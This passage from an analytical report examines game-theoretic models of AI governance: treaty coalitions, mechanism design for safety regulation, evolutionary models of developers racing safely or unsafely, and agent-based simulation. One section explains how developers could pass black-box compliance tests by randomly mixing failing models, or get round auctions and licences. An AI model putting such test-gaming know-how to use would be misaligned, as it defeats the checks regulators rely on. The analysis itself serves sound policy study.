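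This also changes the analysis of minimum participation clauses. In the climate example, the nine remaining parties would want to continue, so their threat to dissolve the treaty isn't credible. In an AI agreement, the threat may be credible, because the remaining parties may prefer to give up their restraint if one outside racer destroys most of its value. MIRI expects parties with their own hardware might abandon the agreement and race if they doubted they could stop a defector. The threat to dissolve the agreement can deter the first departure, but if it fails, the whole agreement collapses. This danger helps explain why MIRI's proposal relies on sanctions and, in extreme cases, the destruction of a defector's hardware.

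The proposal also makes it hard to leave. A state that withdraws would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its computing clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced. As in Grabisch and colleagues' example, such terms would keep existing members from leaving without attracting new ones. They might even deter a state from joining if it was unsure it would want to stay.

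### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers have a strong interest in restraint but little power to impose it alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes their default strategy as a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, keeps its AI under control and respects their sovereignty afterwards. Many have joined the US-led Pax Silica alliance on AI and supply chains, which had 24 members by June 2026 according to IANS's *AI security* (2026).

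Dependence on a superpower has drawbacks too. That month's US export-control directive barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts.

Middle powers have begun to coordinate. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to support this coordination.

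According to Brookings, no coalition of middle powers can match American or Chinese spending. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) instead recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths. In cooperative game theory, this amounts to claiming that the game is convex. If one country's chip equipment is worth more when combined with another's energy and a third's researchers, each new member adds more than the last, and the partners can divide the gains in a way that keeps them together. Pooling several similar research budgets would not have this effect.

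The most ambitious plan is a treaty to prevent superintelligence without waiting for either superpower. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that the treaty take effect once its signatories account for at least 20 per cent of the world's economy and 20 per cent of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, and respond to dangerous research with penalties that rise to full economic isolation. They would act together so that any retaliation fell on all of them.

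Like the five-signature clause in the penalty example, this threshold protects early signatories from paying for sanctions that are too weak to matter. Whether 20 per cent is the right figure depends on what sanctions and retaliation would cost, which nobody has estimated in a coalition model. According to the proposal, a growing coalition could eventually make each superpower want to join, partly to isolate the other, but even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach.

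A superpower retaliating against a coalition could offer one member better terms than the others, and the best target would be a member that the coalition can't replace. The Netherlands is the obvious example, because ASML's monopoly gives it what Chatham House calls a "geopolitical bargaining chip". The United States already has some control over how the Netherlands uses it, since US export rules cover some semiconductor equipment made abroad with American technology. A coalition that relied on Dutch machines to pressure the United States might therefore need American permission to withhold them, or at least a Dutch government willing to defy American rules.

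## Designing rules that self-interested developers will follow

In the models so far, the modeller takes the rules as given and works out how the players will behave. In mechanism design, the designer starts from the desired behaviour and looks for rules, payments and penalties that make it an equilibrium. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls this approach "reverse game theory" and applies it to AI agents rather than to the companies that build them.

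The main difficulty in designing such rules is that developers know things the regulator doesn't. Suppose a regulator wants developers of high-risk models to run a long test, which costs them 20 and makes the model safe, and wants to spare developers of low-risk models. Only the developer knows which kind it has, and if the regulator asks, they will all say "low-risk". Now suppose the regulator fines a developer that says "low-risk" 100 if its model later causes an incident, which happens with 30 per cent of untested high-risk models and 5 per cent of low-risk ones. A high-risk developer that lies expects to pay 30 in fines, more than the cost of the test, so it prefers to take the test. A low-risk developer expects to pay only 5, so it also tells the truth. Any fine between 67 and 400 has this effect.

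A mechanism is incentive compatible if each player does best by being honest, or by acting as the designer intends. It must also meet the participation constraint, which means each player expects at least as much from taking part as from its outside option. If a low-risk developer would earn only 4 from the regulated market, an expected fine of 5 will drive it out, even though the regulator wanted to keep it.

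The revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson established in the 1970s, simplifies the search for a mechanism. Any result that a complicated mechanism can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by one in which players report their private information directly and honest reporting is an equilibrium. If no mechanism of this kind achieves the result the designer wants, no other mechanism will.

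### What no set of rules can achieve

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that when a group chooses among three or more options, and its members might rank them in any order, the only voting rule without lotteries that always makes honesty the best strategy is to let one member decide. Developers who vote on a common safety standard will therefore sometimes gain by misstating their preferences.

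The result doesn't apply if the choice is a single number and each developer likes a proposal less the further it is from that developer's ideal. Suppose five developers want speed limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the rule adopts the middle one, 0.3. The fastest developer can't raise the limit by asking for 1.0 instead of 0.9. Developers have no incentive to misreport their preferences under this rule, but it doesn't guarantee that 0.3 is safe.

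Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose one developer could pause for a month and a rival is willing to pay it to do so. The cost of the pause and its value to the rival each lie between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Without outside money, no voluntary mechanism can complete every deal in which the value exceeds the cost. The best one completes a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so it misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals and 16 per cent of the possible gains.

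### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a developer gains 40 by skipping safety work, and an auditor catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty F. A rule requiring the work is incentive compatible if the expected penalty, pF, is at least 40. If p is 0.25, F must be at least 160. If the developer can pay only 100, p must be at least 0.4.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) proposes international agreements that cost more to violate than to follow. The expected cost of a violation depends on both the penalty and the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty must be more than four times the cost of compliance.

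Confiscating the gain from skipping safety work reduces the penalty needed to deter it. At a detection probability of 0.25, the penalty can fall from 160 to 120 if a developer that is caught also loses the 40 it gained. Auditing mistakes raise the penalty needed. If the auditor wrongly fails 5 per cent of careful developers, they also risk the penalty, so without confiscation it must rise from 160 to 200. A careful developer then expects to lose 10 in mistaken penalties, on top of the 40 it forgoes by doing the work, and will take part only if doing so is worth at least 50.

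Without a penalty, detection cannot deter violations, however likely it is. A voluntary scheme can impose penalties, but a member will leave rather than accept a penalty greater than the value of its membership. If the detection probability is 0.25, membership must be worth at least 160 for the penalty to deter violations. The White House accord has no penalties, so any deterrent has to come from customers, investors or governments that learn of a bad audit.

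Developers can easily drop promises that carry no penalty. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years (Gan). In May 2024, it disbanded the team doing that work (Tan).

### Paying developers to exceed the standard

A minimum standard gives developers no reason to do more than it requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to give them a reason. In its scheme, each developer spends money on making its model compliant and submits the model to a regulator, which bans any model below the standard and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the more compliant model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review. This is an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent.

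Suppose it costs 50 to meet the standard, and the developers that take part value the premium at anything from 0 to 50, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer that values the premium at v spends 50 + v²/100. One that values it at 30 spends 59, and one that values it at 50 spends 75. On average, developers spend 8.3 more than the standard requires and receive premiums worth 16.7 to them. Half the premium's value therefore goes into extra compliance, and the other half is profit that attracts developers that would otherwise have stayed out.

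Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent compared with a plain standard. Both figures are calculated from assumed distributions of developers' values, and no real company took part. The 20 per cent is an increase in spending on compliance, which may not raise safety by the same proportion. The 15 per cent is the increase in the share of developers that find it worthwhile to submit a model, and it almost disappears when the standard is very cheap or very expensive to meet.

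The comparison also favours the auction, because the regulator has a premium to give away in the auction and nothing under the plain standard. In a fairer test, the regulator would spend the same money on helping developers meet the plain standard. The bid formulas assume that every developer takes part if its total value, including the premium, exceeds the cost of meeting the standard, although some of these developers would expect a loss.

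### Standards that developers can game by mixing models

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which standards a regulator can enforce if it can only test a model's behaviour from outside. In their scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, whose value depends on the test results. The scheme works if non-compliant developers can't expect to profit from any licence, while each compliant developer can expect to profit from at least one.

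A licence can work like a bet. Suppose a model must respond safely more than 90 per cent of the time. The developer's stake starts at the amount of the licence fee, grows by 10 per cent after each safe response and shrinks by 90 per cent after each unsafe one. If the model is safe exactly 90 per cent of the time, the developer breaks even on average. At 97 per cent, the expected stake grows by 7 per cent with each test, and at 85 per cent it shrinks by 5 per cent. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows its model best.

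Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. With one further technical condition, the failing test results form what statisticians call a credal set. Checklists often break this rule about mixtures. Suppose a standard allows at most one dangerous response per thousand requests about hacking, and one per thousand about pathogens. Model A gives 1.5 and 0.1, and model B gives 0.1 and 1.5, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to A or B at random gets 0.8 on both counts and passes, although neither model has improved and the total number of dangerous responses is the same.

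The regulator can't fix this by redesigning the licence. A licence's expected value for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B, so a licence that is profitable for the mixture is profitable for at least one of the failing models. Withholding that licence would also exclude any single model with a rate of 0.8 for both hacking and pathogens. The regulator could instead limit the sum of the two rates to 1.5. A, B and the mixture would then all fail, but a model with a rate of 1.4 for hacking and zero for pathogens would pass.

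In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a regulator tested separately for three forbidden patterns of behaviour, and a developer that mixed all three still received a profitable licence.

### A tax on cooperation between laboratories

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) applies the idea to laboratories that could gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries but find such deals expensive to arrange. A matchmaker arranges the deals cheaply, charges a fee equal to the added danger from faster progress, and spends the money on alignment research. Laboratories are free to refuse, but they use the matchmaker if the fee is less than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves.

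In Tan's model, states in the "suicide region" deploy AGI even though they expect a loss. Kapelko proves that this region closes in finite time if deals keep coming and the research adds little to capability. The paper assumes the fee will be small compared with the gains from cooperating, but this may be false when the danger is large.

Suppose, as in the earlier example for Tan's model, that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and that the disaster loss is 400. Suppose also that safety work lasts four years, the value of AGI grows by 20 per cent a year, and a deal adds 10 per cent to the value of two projects worth 100 each. The deal is worth 20, but Kapelko's formula sets the fee at 32, so the laboratories refuse. If they can arrange the deal themselves for 15, they do so and pay no fee. If arranging it would cost 25, they don't cooperate. In that case the tax prevents a harmful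 deal, as it should, but raises no money for research.

The laboratories could also reduce the fee by understating what a deal is worth, since they know this better than the matchmaker. The money can also do harm if the research it funds advances capability. Kapelko shows that if too much of the research does so, safety cannot win the race, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the model, any such spillover makes the scheme fail once there are enough deals.

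### Making the leader liable

Tan proposes breaking the symmetry that makes the size of a disaster irrelevant to the choice between leading and following. Only the leader would put up a deposit, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, before deploying AGI. In the earlier example, the deposit could be 800, twice the disaster loss, and the leader would forfeit it if its AGI turned out to be misaligned. Leading would then be better than following only if AGI were worth more than 212.5, instead of 12.5. Deployment benefits the two states jointly above the same threshold of 212.5.

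Tan describes this as eliminating the suicide region, but the leader's own break-even point rises too, from 112.5 to 312.5, because it might lose its deposit. Between 212.5 and 312.5, each state still deploys at an expected loss to itself, but the two states now gain on balance if whoever receives the forfeited deposit is counted.

Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks the scheme works best for disasters that society would survive. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat.

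The necessary deposit also depends on when the leader forfeits it. In Tan's equation, the leader loses it only if the AGI is misaligned, but in the accompanying text, the leader loses it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the AGI is misaligned. Under the text's rule, the loss would be certain rather than 20 per cent likely, so a deposit of 160 would deter uncertified deployment as strongly as 800 does in the equation. But a leader with a certificate would risk no deposit, so safety would depend entirely on the certifier's judgement.

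### Changing the price of computing power

A regulator that can't measure safety may still be able to influence prices. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, α and β measure how strongly safety and performance, respectively, respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely when θ is greater than α/β, and more likely when θ is smaller.

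Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 per cent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 per cent, because the gain in performance adds more risk than the gain in safety removes. A tax on computing power would therefore help when θ is 1.5 and do harm when it is 0.5. The regulator needs to know θ to decide whether to impose the tax, though it doesn't have to measure any model's safety.

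Jensen and colleagues also study subsidies that discount computing power, which a developer can use for either purpose. A large enough discount for one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. Smaller discounts can backfire. If the regulator favours a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rival, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and the favoured developer may not be able to offset the added risk. Subsidising the developer that fears disaster less is sometimes safer. These results come from solving the model at many parameter values, mostly with two developers, and are not proofs.

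Paying for safety work directly would avoid some of these problems, but the regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research. Gan considers this harder than telling whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. In Gan's simulations, a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing power that goes to safety research before it knows how productive this research will be, as long as the research doesn't also advance capability.

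### How developers could get round these schemes

Every scheme except compute pricing relies on someone's estimate of safety or harm. The auction encourages a developer to raise its test score rather than make its model safer whenever that is cheaper, since every extra point improves its chance of the premium. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the tests to future work. Singh and colleagues allow for luck in the test results when designing their licences, but assume that a model behaves in use as it did when tested. Tests for rare failures would also have to be enormous, since showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests takes about three million requests without a failure.

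Collusion is a risk because there are few frontier developers and they interact repeatedly. In the auction, they could all agree to do no more than meet the standard. If the regulator broke ties by lot, each would save 8.3 on average and still win as many premiums. One could cheat by spending slightly more, but the others could retaliate in the next auction. The licensing scheme is less exposed to collusion because a developer's result doesn't depend on its rivals'. Under Tan's scheme, a developer is more likely to collude with the certifier than with a rival. The matchmaker gives rivals a reason to meet and share plans, which could also help them fix prices. A developer that gets computing power at a discount could resell it to a rival that pays full price.

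Developers can also leave a regulated market if they expect to earn more elsewhere. In the auction example, a developer that values deployment at 60 and the premium at 30 expects to gain 19 by taking part. If it could earn 20 by releasing its model only in a country without a standard, it would do that instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar problem for everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not for catastrophes. A minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the model's provider out of the market. A large country can set a stricter standard than a small one because developers lose more by leaving its market.

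The other schemes have the same weakness. A tax on computing power in one country encourages developers to rent it in another, and a deposit binds only those who need permission to deploy. Kapelko accepts that national AI programmes could ignore the matchmaker. American and Chinese lawmakers also appear to be retreating from more ambitious regulation because neither government wants to fall behind the other, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

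### Mechanisms with no government above them

No authority can fine or tax the United States or China, or seize their deposits. A mechanism between them must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must want to carry out its part, including any punishment, when the time comes.

This rules out more than fines. The revelation principle assumes that the designer can commit in advance to how it will use what the players report. If a state admits that it is behind and its rival can exploit the admission, reporting honestly is no longer its best strategy. There is also no treasury to subsidise deals that private information would otherwise block, unless the parties or other countries fund one. The participation constraint must also hold throughout the agreement, not just at signing, because a state can leave at any time.

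The remaining penalties are ones the parties can impose themselves, such as resuming development or cutting off trade. In the audit example, if a rival's response would reduce the violator's payoff by 100, inspectors must catch at least 40 per cent of violations to deter them.

Designers can also reduce what a violator gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that verification makes an agreement more stable because a state that detects a violation can abandon the agreement before the violator builds up a large lead. Suppose the gain of 40 builds up evenly over a year and stops growing once the rival responds. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, each after three months, the necessary penalty falls from 160 to 130. If they catch every violation, again after three months, it falls to 10. Quick detection therefore does little to reduce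 the necessary penalty when inspectors miss most violations.

Of the five proposals, only compute pricing can apply to a country that hasn't agreed to it, because the countries that control the chip supply can raise the price or refuse to sell.

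## Evolutionary models of safe and unsafe development

Some of the games in earlier sections have two equilibria, one in which developers race and one in which they pace, and the game doesn't determine which they will reach. Evolutionary game theory gives an answer by assuming that players look at how well others are doing and tend to copy the more successful, rather than calculating their best strategy.

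*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) traces the method to a 1973 paper in which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed contests between animals. In biology, successful strategies spread because the animals that use them leave more offspring, whereas in models of AI development, the players are companies or research teams, and successful strategies spread because other players adopt them.

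### Copying instead of calculating

The modeller starts with a population of teams, often 100, and gives each one a strategy. The teams meet in repeated races, and each earns an average payoff. Then a randomly chosen team compares its payoff with that of another team, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Here Δ is the other team's payoff minus the team's own, and β is the selection strength, which measures how strongly that difference affects whether the team copies the other. If β is 2 and Δ is 1, the team copies the other with probability 0.88. If β is 0.01, the probability is about 0.50, and Δ would have to be 200 to raise it to 0.88.

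Copying alone would eventually leave only one strategy, so teams also occasionally switch at random, which modellers call mutation. If mutations are rare, each new strategy either dies out or takes over the population before the next one appears. The modeller calculates how likely each takeover is and uses this to work out the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

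When a large population has two strategies to choose from, it spends more time using the risk-dominant one, which is the strategy that earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either. In the stag hunt with a disaster loss of 400, a side needed to be 75 per cent confident that its rival would pace before pacing was worthwhile. That is above 50 per cent, so racing is risk-dominant. Pacing becomes risk-dominant when the loss exceeds 500.

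### A race between safe and unsafe teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams that each need to complete W steps of development to win a prize B. A safe team pays a cost c at each step and advances at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids the cost and advances at a higher speed, s. At every step the teams also divide a smaller benefit, b, in proportion to their speeds. A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch it at any step, in which case it earns nothing from that step.

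A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous step.

In a short race, the prize is so much larger than the earnings along the way that those earnings can be ignored here. Suppose B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per step at safe speed. Two safe teams tie and get 50 each per step. Two unsafe teams also tie but finish sooner, and each gets 50s(1 − p) per step. If an unsafe team meets a safe one, the unsafe team gets 100s(1 − p) per step and the safe team gets nothing.

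Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe teams when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety is risk-dominant when 50 exceeds 150s(1 − p), or p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Risk of a setback | Two safe teams get | Two unsafe teams get | Unsafe team gets against a safe one | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 67.5 | 135 | Unsafe |
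| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

A safety rule helps only in the middle region, where unsafe work spreads even though every team would do better if all were safe. At a risk of 0.9, teams choose safety without a rule. At 0.1, a rule that made both teams safe would cut their payoffs from 67.5 to 50. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating before anyone knows how risky the technology is and how fast it is developing. However, Han acknowledges in a 2023 overview that data on both are usually missing early on.

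The low-risk region, where speed is collectively better, depends partly on the assumption that finishing early has value. The model builds this in by measuring payoffs per step, as if the teams could start another race immediately. If they could win the prize only once and didn't care when, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk, so the region would disappear. Safety would then become risk-dominant at a risk of 0.67.

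The other assumption is that a setback harms only the unsafe team. Han and colleagues test this by letting a setback destroy a safe rival's earnings too, and find that the boundaries for a short race don't move. But a safe team that has lost the prize has almost no earnings to destroy. If a setback also took from each team an amount equal to the prize, the boundaries would fall from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.11 and 0.47. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, defends the focus on individual risk by arguing that many of the most severe risks may fall first on an AI system's developers and immediate users. This argument fits a failed product better than a catastrophe that reaches everyone. The model's "collectively better" also counts only the teams' payoffs, not the public's.

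### When the race is long

If the prize is very distant, earnings at each step matter most. Suppose b is 4, c is 1, unsafe teams are again 50 per cent faster and nobody inspects them. Two safe teams then earn 1 each per step and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk, so unsafe work is collectively better when p is below 0.5. But the conditional strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe work whenever p is above 0.25. Between these values, teams may work safely even though they would earn more if they all worked unsafely, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage them to take risks.

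Without inspections, this conclusion depends entirely on the conditional strategy. If teams can only be always safe or always unsafe, safety isn't risk-dominant until the risk reaches 0.64, so teams are too reckless between 0.5 and 0.64. In the payoff table, a conditional team also suffers no setback once it starts copying an unsafe rival. If it faced the same risk as the rival, its boundary would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and there would be no excess caution to correct.

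Inspections can make teams too careful even without conditional strategies. If inspectors catch an unsafe team at half of its steps, always being safe is risk-dominant at any level of risk. Yet two unsafe teams would still earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 0.33.

### More competitors, and some with many rivals

With N teams in each short race, the upper boundary becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5, it rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.94 with five, while the lower boundary stays at 0.33. Regulation would therefore help over a wider range of risks. A single unsafe team can take the whole prize, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

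In the models described so far, any team can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams on networks in which they compete with and copy only their neighbours. On a regular grid, where every team has the same number of neighbours, the results barely change. When a few teams have many neighbours and most have few, unsafe work becomes much less common in short races.

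The reason is that rivals copy a well-connected team, and their choices then affect what it earns. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe team with 20 safe rivals earns 1,200 per step, but only 600 once they have copied it. A safe team whose 20 rivals have copied it earns 1,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that making a small number of the best-connected teams permanently safe can shift much of the population towards safety. In long races, converting one team in 1,000 is usually enough, even where faster development would have been collectively better.

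Dividing each team's payoff by its number of rivals nearly eliminates this effect, so it requires teams to copy those with the highest total profit rather than the highest profit per market. It also requires some teams to have many more rivals than others. That may be true of the AI industry as a whole, but the five frontier developers that signed the White House accord all compete with one another.

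### Commitments that teams can refuse

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that punishing unsafe teams can slow them down but can also stifle useful innovation, while rewarding safe teams can in some cases speed up development without making it less safe. A regulator that doesn't know the level of risk can't tell whether punishment will help or harm.

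In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose penalising only teams that break a voluntary agreement to work safely. In their model, two teams can make such an agreement before each race. There are five types of team. Two refuse to commit, one always working safely and the other always unsafely. Two commit and keep their word, but only one of these punishes a rival that breaks its commitment. The fifth commits and then cheats. Honest committers work unsafely against any rival that refuses to commit.

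When an honest committer meets an unsafe team that has refused to commit, both work unsafely and get the same payoff. The comparison between them then depends only on what each gets against its own kind, which is 50 for committers and 50s(1 − p) for unsafe teams. Leaving aside cheats and the cost of making agreements, committing is therefore risk-dominant whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety becomes collectively better at the same threshold, so the scheme works without anyone having to estimate the risk.

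A player using the conditional strategy can't achieve this in a short race, because they learn that a rival is unsafe only after the first step. By then they are half a step behind, and in this model they lose the entire prize as a result. A commitment reveals the rival's intentions before the race begins.

Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares penalties for all unsafe development with penalties only for broken commitments. Both reduce unsafe development at intermediate risk, but penalties for all unsafe development also suppress it at low risk, where it is collectively better.

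The penalty has to hurt the cheat more than it hurts the team that imposes it. In the most favourable case that Han, Lenaerts and colleagues illustrate, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is faster. In a less favourable case, the punisher's speed falls to zero and some cheats survive. The results are similar if an outside institution imposes the penalties.

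When cheating carries no penalty, as in the White House accord, a cheat facing an honest committer at a risk of 0.6 gets a payoff of 60 and the committer gets nothing. The scheme is also harsher than "voluntary" suggests, because its members abandon their own precautions when another party refuses to commit. This adds to the danger if a disaster would harm everyone.

### Adding users, regulators and journalists

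*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing race models for leaving out users, whose trust affects what developers can sell. Several newer models include users as a separate population, so that users copy other users and developers copy other developers. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add regulators as a third population, since regulators also have their own costs and interests. In that model, regulation is effective and development is safe only if users base their trust on how well the regulators do their job.

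Users need some way to find out whether a product is safe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, who can either investigate or guess. In its main example, a developer earns 4 if users adopt its product and pays 0.5 to make it safe. If commentators reliably expose unsafe products, users avoid them. An unsafe developer then earns nothing and a safe one earns 3.5, so developers choose safety without a regulator.

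However, commentators investigate only if their reputation depends on it. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, and a commentator gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong. If all users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1. When reputational rewards and penalties are weak, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can check products themselves, and defines trust as checking less often. A developer whose user adopts a product and never checks it chooses safety only if the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the cost of safety. If the user checks every time and stops using an unsafe product, safety can be worthwhile even with a small penalty. But users who check a safe product do slightly worse than those who don't, so successful safety work encourages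 users to stop checking.

In one set of simulations, the penalty is 0.1 and the cost of safety is 0.5. When the cost of checking is low, all the developers become safe. When each check costs 0.5, the population cycles as users check less, developers become unsafe, and users start checking again. When each check costs 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and most users then abandon the technology. If the penalty exceeded the cost of safety, safety would no longer depend on users checking, although such a penalty may be hard to set in practice.

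### Are AI companies an evolving population?

One objection to these models is that a handful of companies with lawyers, forecasters and strategy departments is not a population of imitators. Defenders reply that the equations describe learning, and a company may well shorten its tests after seeing a rival prosper by doing so. Bashir and colleagues also replace imitation with reinforcement learning, in which players learn from their own results, and report that this version supports their main findings.

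The objection that companies calculate rather than imitate makes no difference for much of Han and colleagues' short race. At s = 1.5 and a risk below 0.67, unsafe work is the better choice whatever the rival does, so companies that calculate would choose it too. Above 0.67 the game is a stag hunt, and calculating companies could agree on safety, while imitators mostly stay unsafe until the risk reaches 0.78.

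Imitators are more reckless in a small population. With Z teams, the upper boundary for two-team races is 1 − (Z − 2)/((3Z − 2)s), which is 0.83 for six teams, compared with 0.78 for a very large number. With only two teams, safety never has the advantage. The unsafe team always earns more than its safe rival, and because imitators respond to relative payoffs, the rival tends to copy it even if both then end up worse off.

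Learning also requires results that others can see. The teams in these models compare average payoffs that already include the risk of a setback, whereas real companies see only what has happened so far. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe team that beats a safe one gets 60 per step on average, but others would see it getting 150 if it had escaped a setback. Companies that imitate others would therefore underestimate the risk of rare disasters until one occurred, and they could not learn from a catastrophe that ended the race for everyone. The models are better suited to decisions that companies make repeatedly, such as how long to test each product, than to a single decision about whether to build superintelligence.

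### How the settings change the answer

The effect of selection strength, β, depends on the units of payoff, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. In Han and colleagues' model, β doesn't move the boundaries, but it determines how strongly the population favours safe or unsafe behaviour on either side of them. In one example, 100 teams that are either always safe or always unsafe compete in the short race at a risk of 0.6, with rare mutations. They are almost never safe at β = 0.1, the value in the paper's main results, but are safe 12 per cent of the time at 0.001 and 45 per cent at 0.0001. A modeller who chose the lowest value might report that teams were undecided, although their incentives were the same.

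Frequent mutation also pushes the result towards an even mixture. In a large population with β at 1, about 5 per cent of teams are safe at any time if teams choose at random in 10 per cent of their decisions, and 29 per cent are safe if they choose at random in half. Neither figure is evidence of whether safe development benefits a team. Experiments can help to set β and the mutation rate, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits a model of this kind to the choices of human players.

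The list of strategies is harder to settle, because the modeller has to think of them all. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. The most common strategy is still "always unsafe" at a maximum risk of 0.1 and "conditionally safe" at 0.9, but at 0.6 it is the fourth strategy. When two teams use this strategy against each other, both stay unsafe, so they behave just like two always-unsafe teams. But if one of them switched to safe work, the other would follow at the next step, which an always-unsafe team would never do.

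## Agent-based simulations, war games and language-model players

Evolutionary models can be solved because the teams in a population are alike and choose from a short list of strategies. Real developers differ in size, caution and what they know about each other, and a model of six different developers rarely has a simple solution. A modeller can instead simulate them with an agent-based model, a computer program in which many separately specified actors follow decision rules, and observe the overall outcome.

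A simulation covers only the parameter values that somebody tried, whereas a formula covers all of them and shows why a result holds. Simulation is therefore worthwhile only when the features that make a problem too complex for a formula could change the answer. Climate policy is a typical case. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026), a repeated game between countries becomes too complex to solve once countries make commitments over time, choose several actions at once and face delayed effects from emissions.

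### Building an agent-based model

For example, the **actors** could be six developers that decide every quarter whether to race or pace. Their **decision rule** is to race if enough rivals raced in the previous quarter. The first developer always races, the second needs one rival to have raced, the third needs two, and so on up to the sixth, which needs five. If they all start by pacing, one more developer starts racing each quarter, and all six are racing by the sixth quarter.

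If the second developer instead waits until two rivals are racing, only the first ever races. The average threshold rises only from 2.5 to 2.7, so a model that gave all six developers the average threshold would not show the difference. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) used thresholds of this kind to explain riots.

The network determines which developers can see what others are doing. In the original version, if the third developer can't see what the second is doing, only the first two race.

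The **schedule**, the order in which the actors choose, can create results by itself. Suppose that in the version where the second developer holds out, it races for one quarter by mistake. If all six actors choose at the same time, the second and third developers then take turns racing forever. If the actors choose one after another and see the latest choices, the second developer goes back to pacing if it moves before the third, but all six end up racing if the third moves first.

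If the order is random, half of such mistakes start a full race, so a single run is little help in estimating that share. An estimate from 100 runs will fall within about 10 percentage points of the true 50 per cent in 95 cases out of 100, and an estimate from 1,000 runs will fall within about 3.

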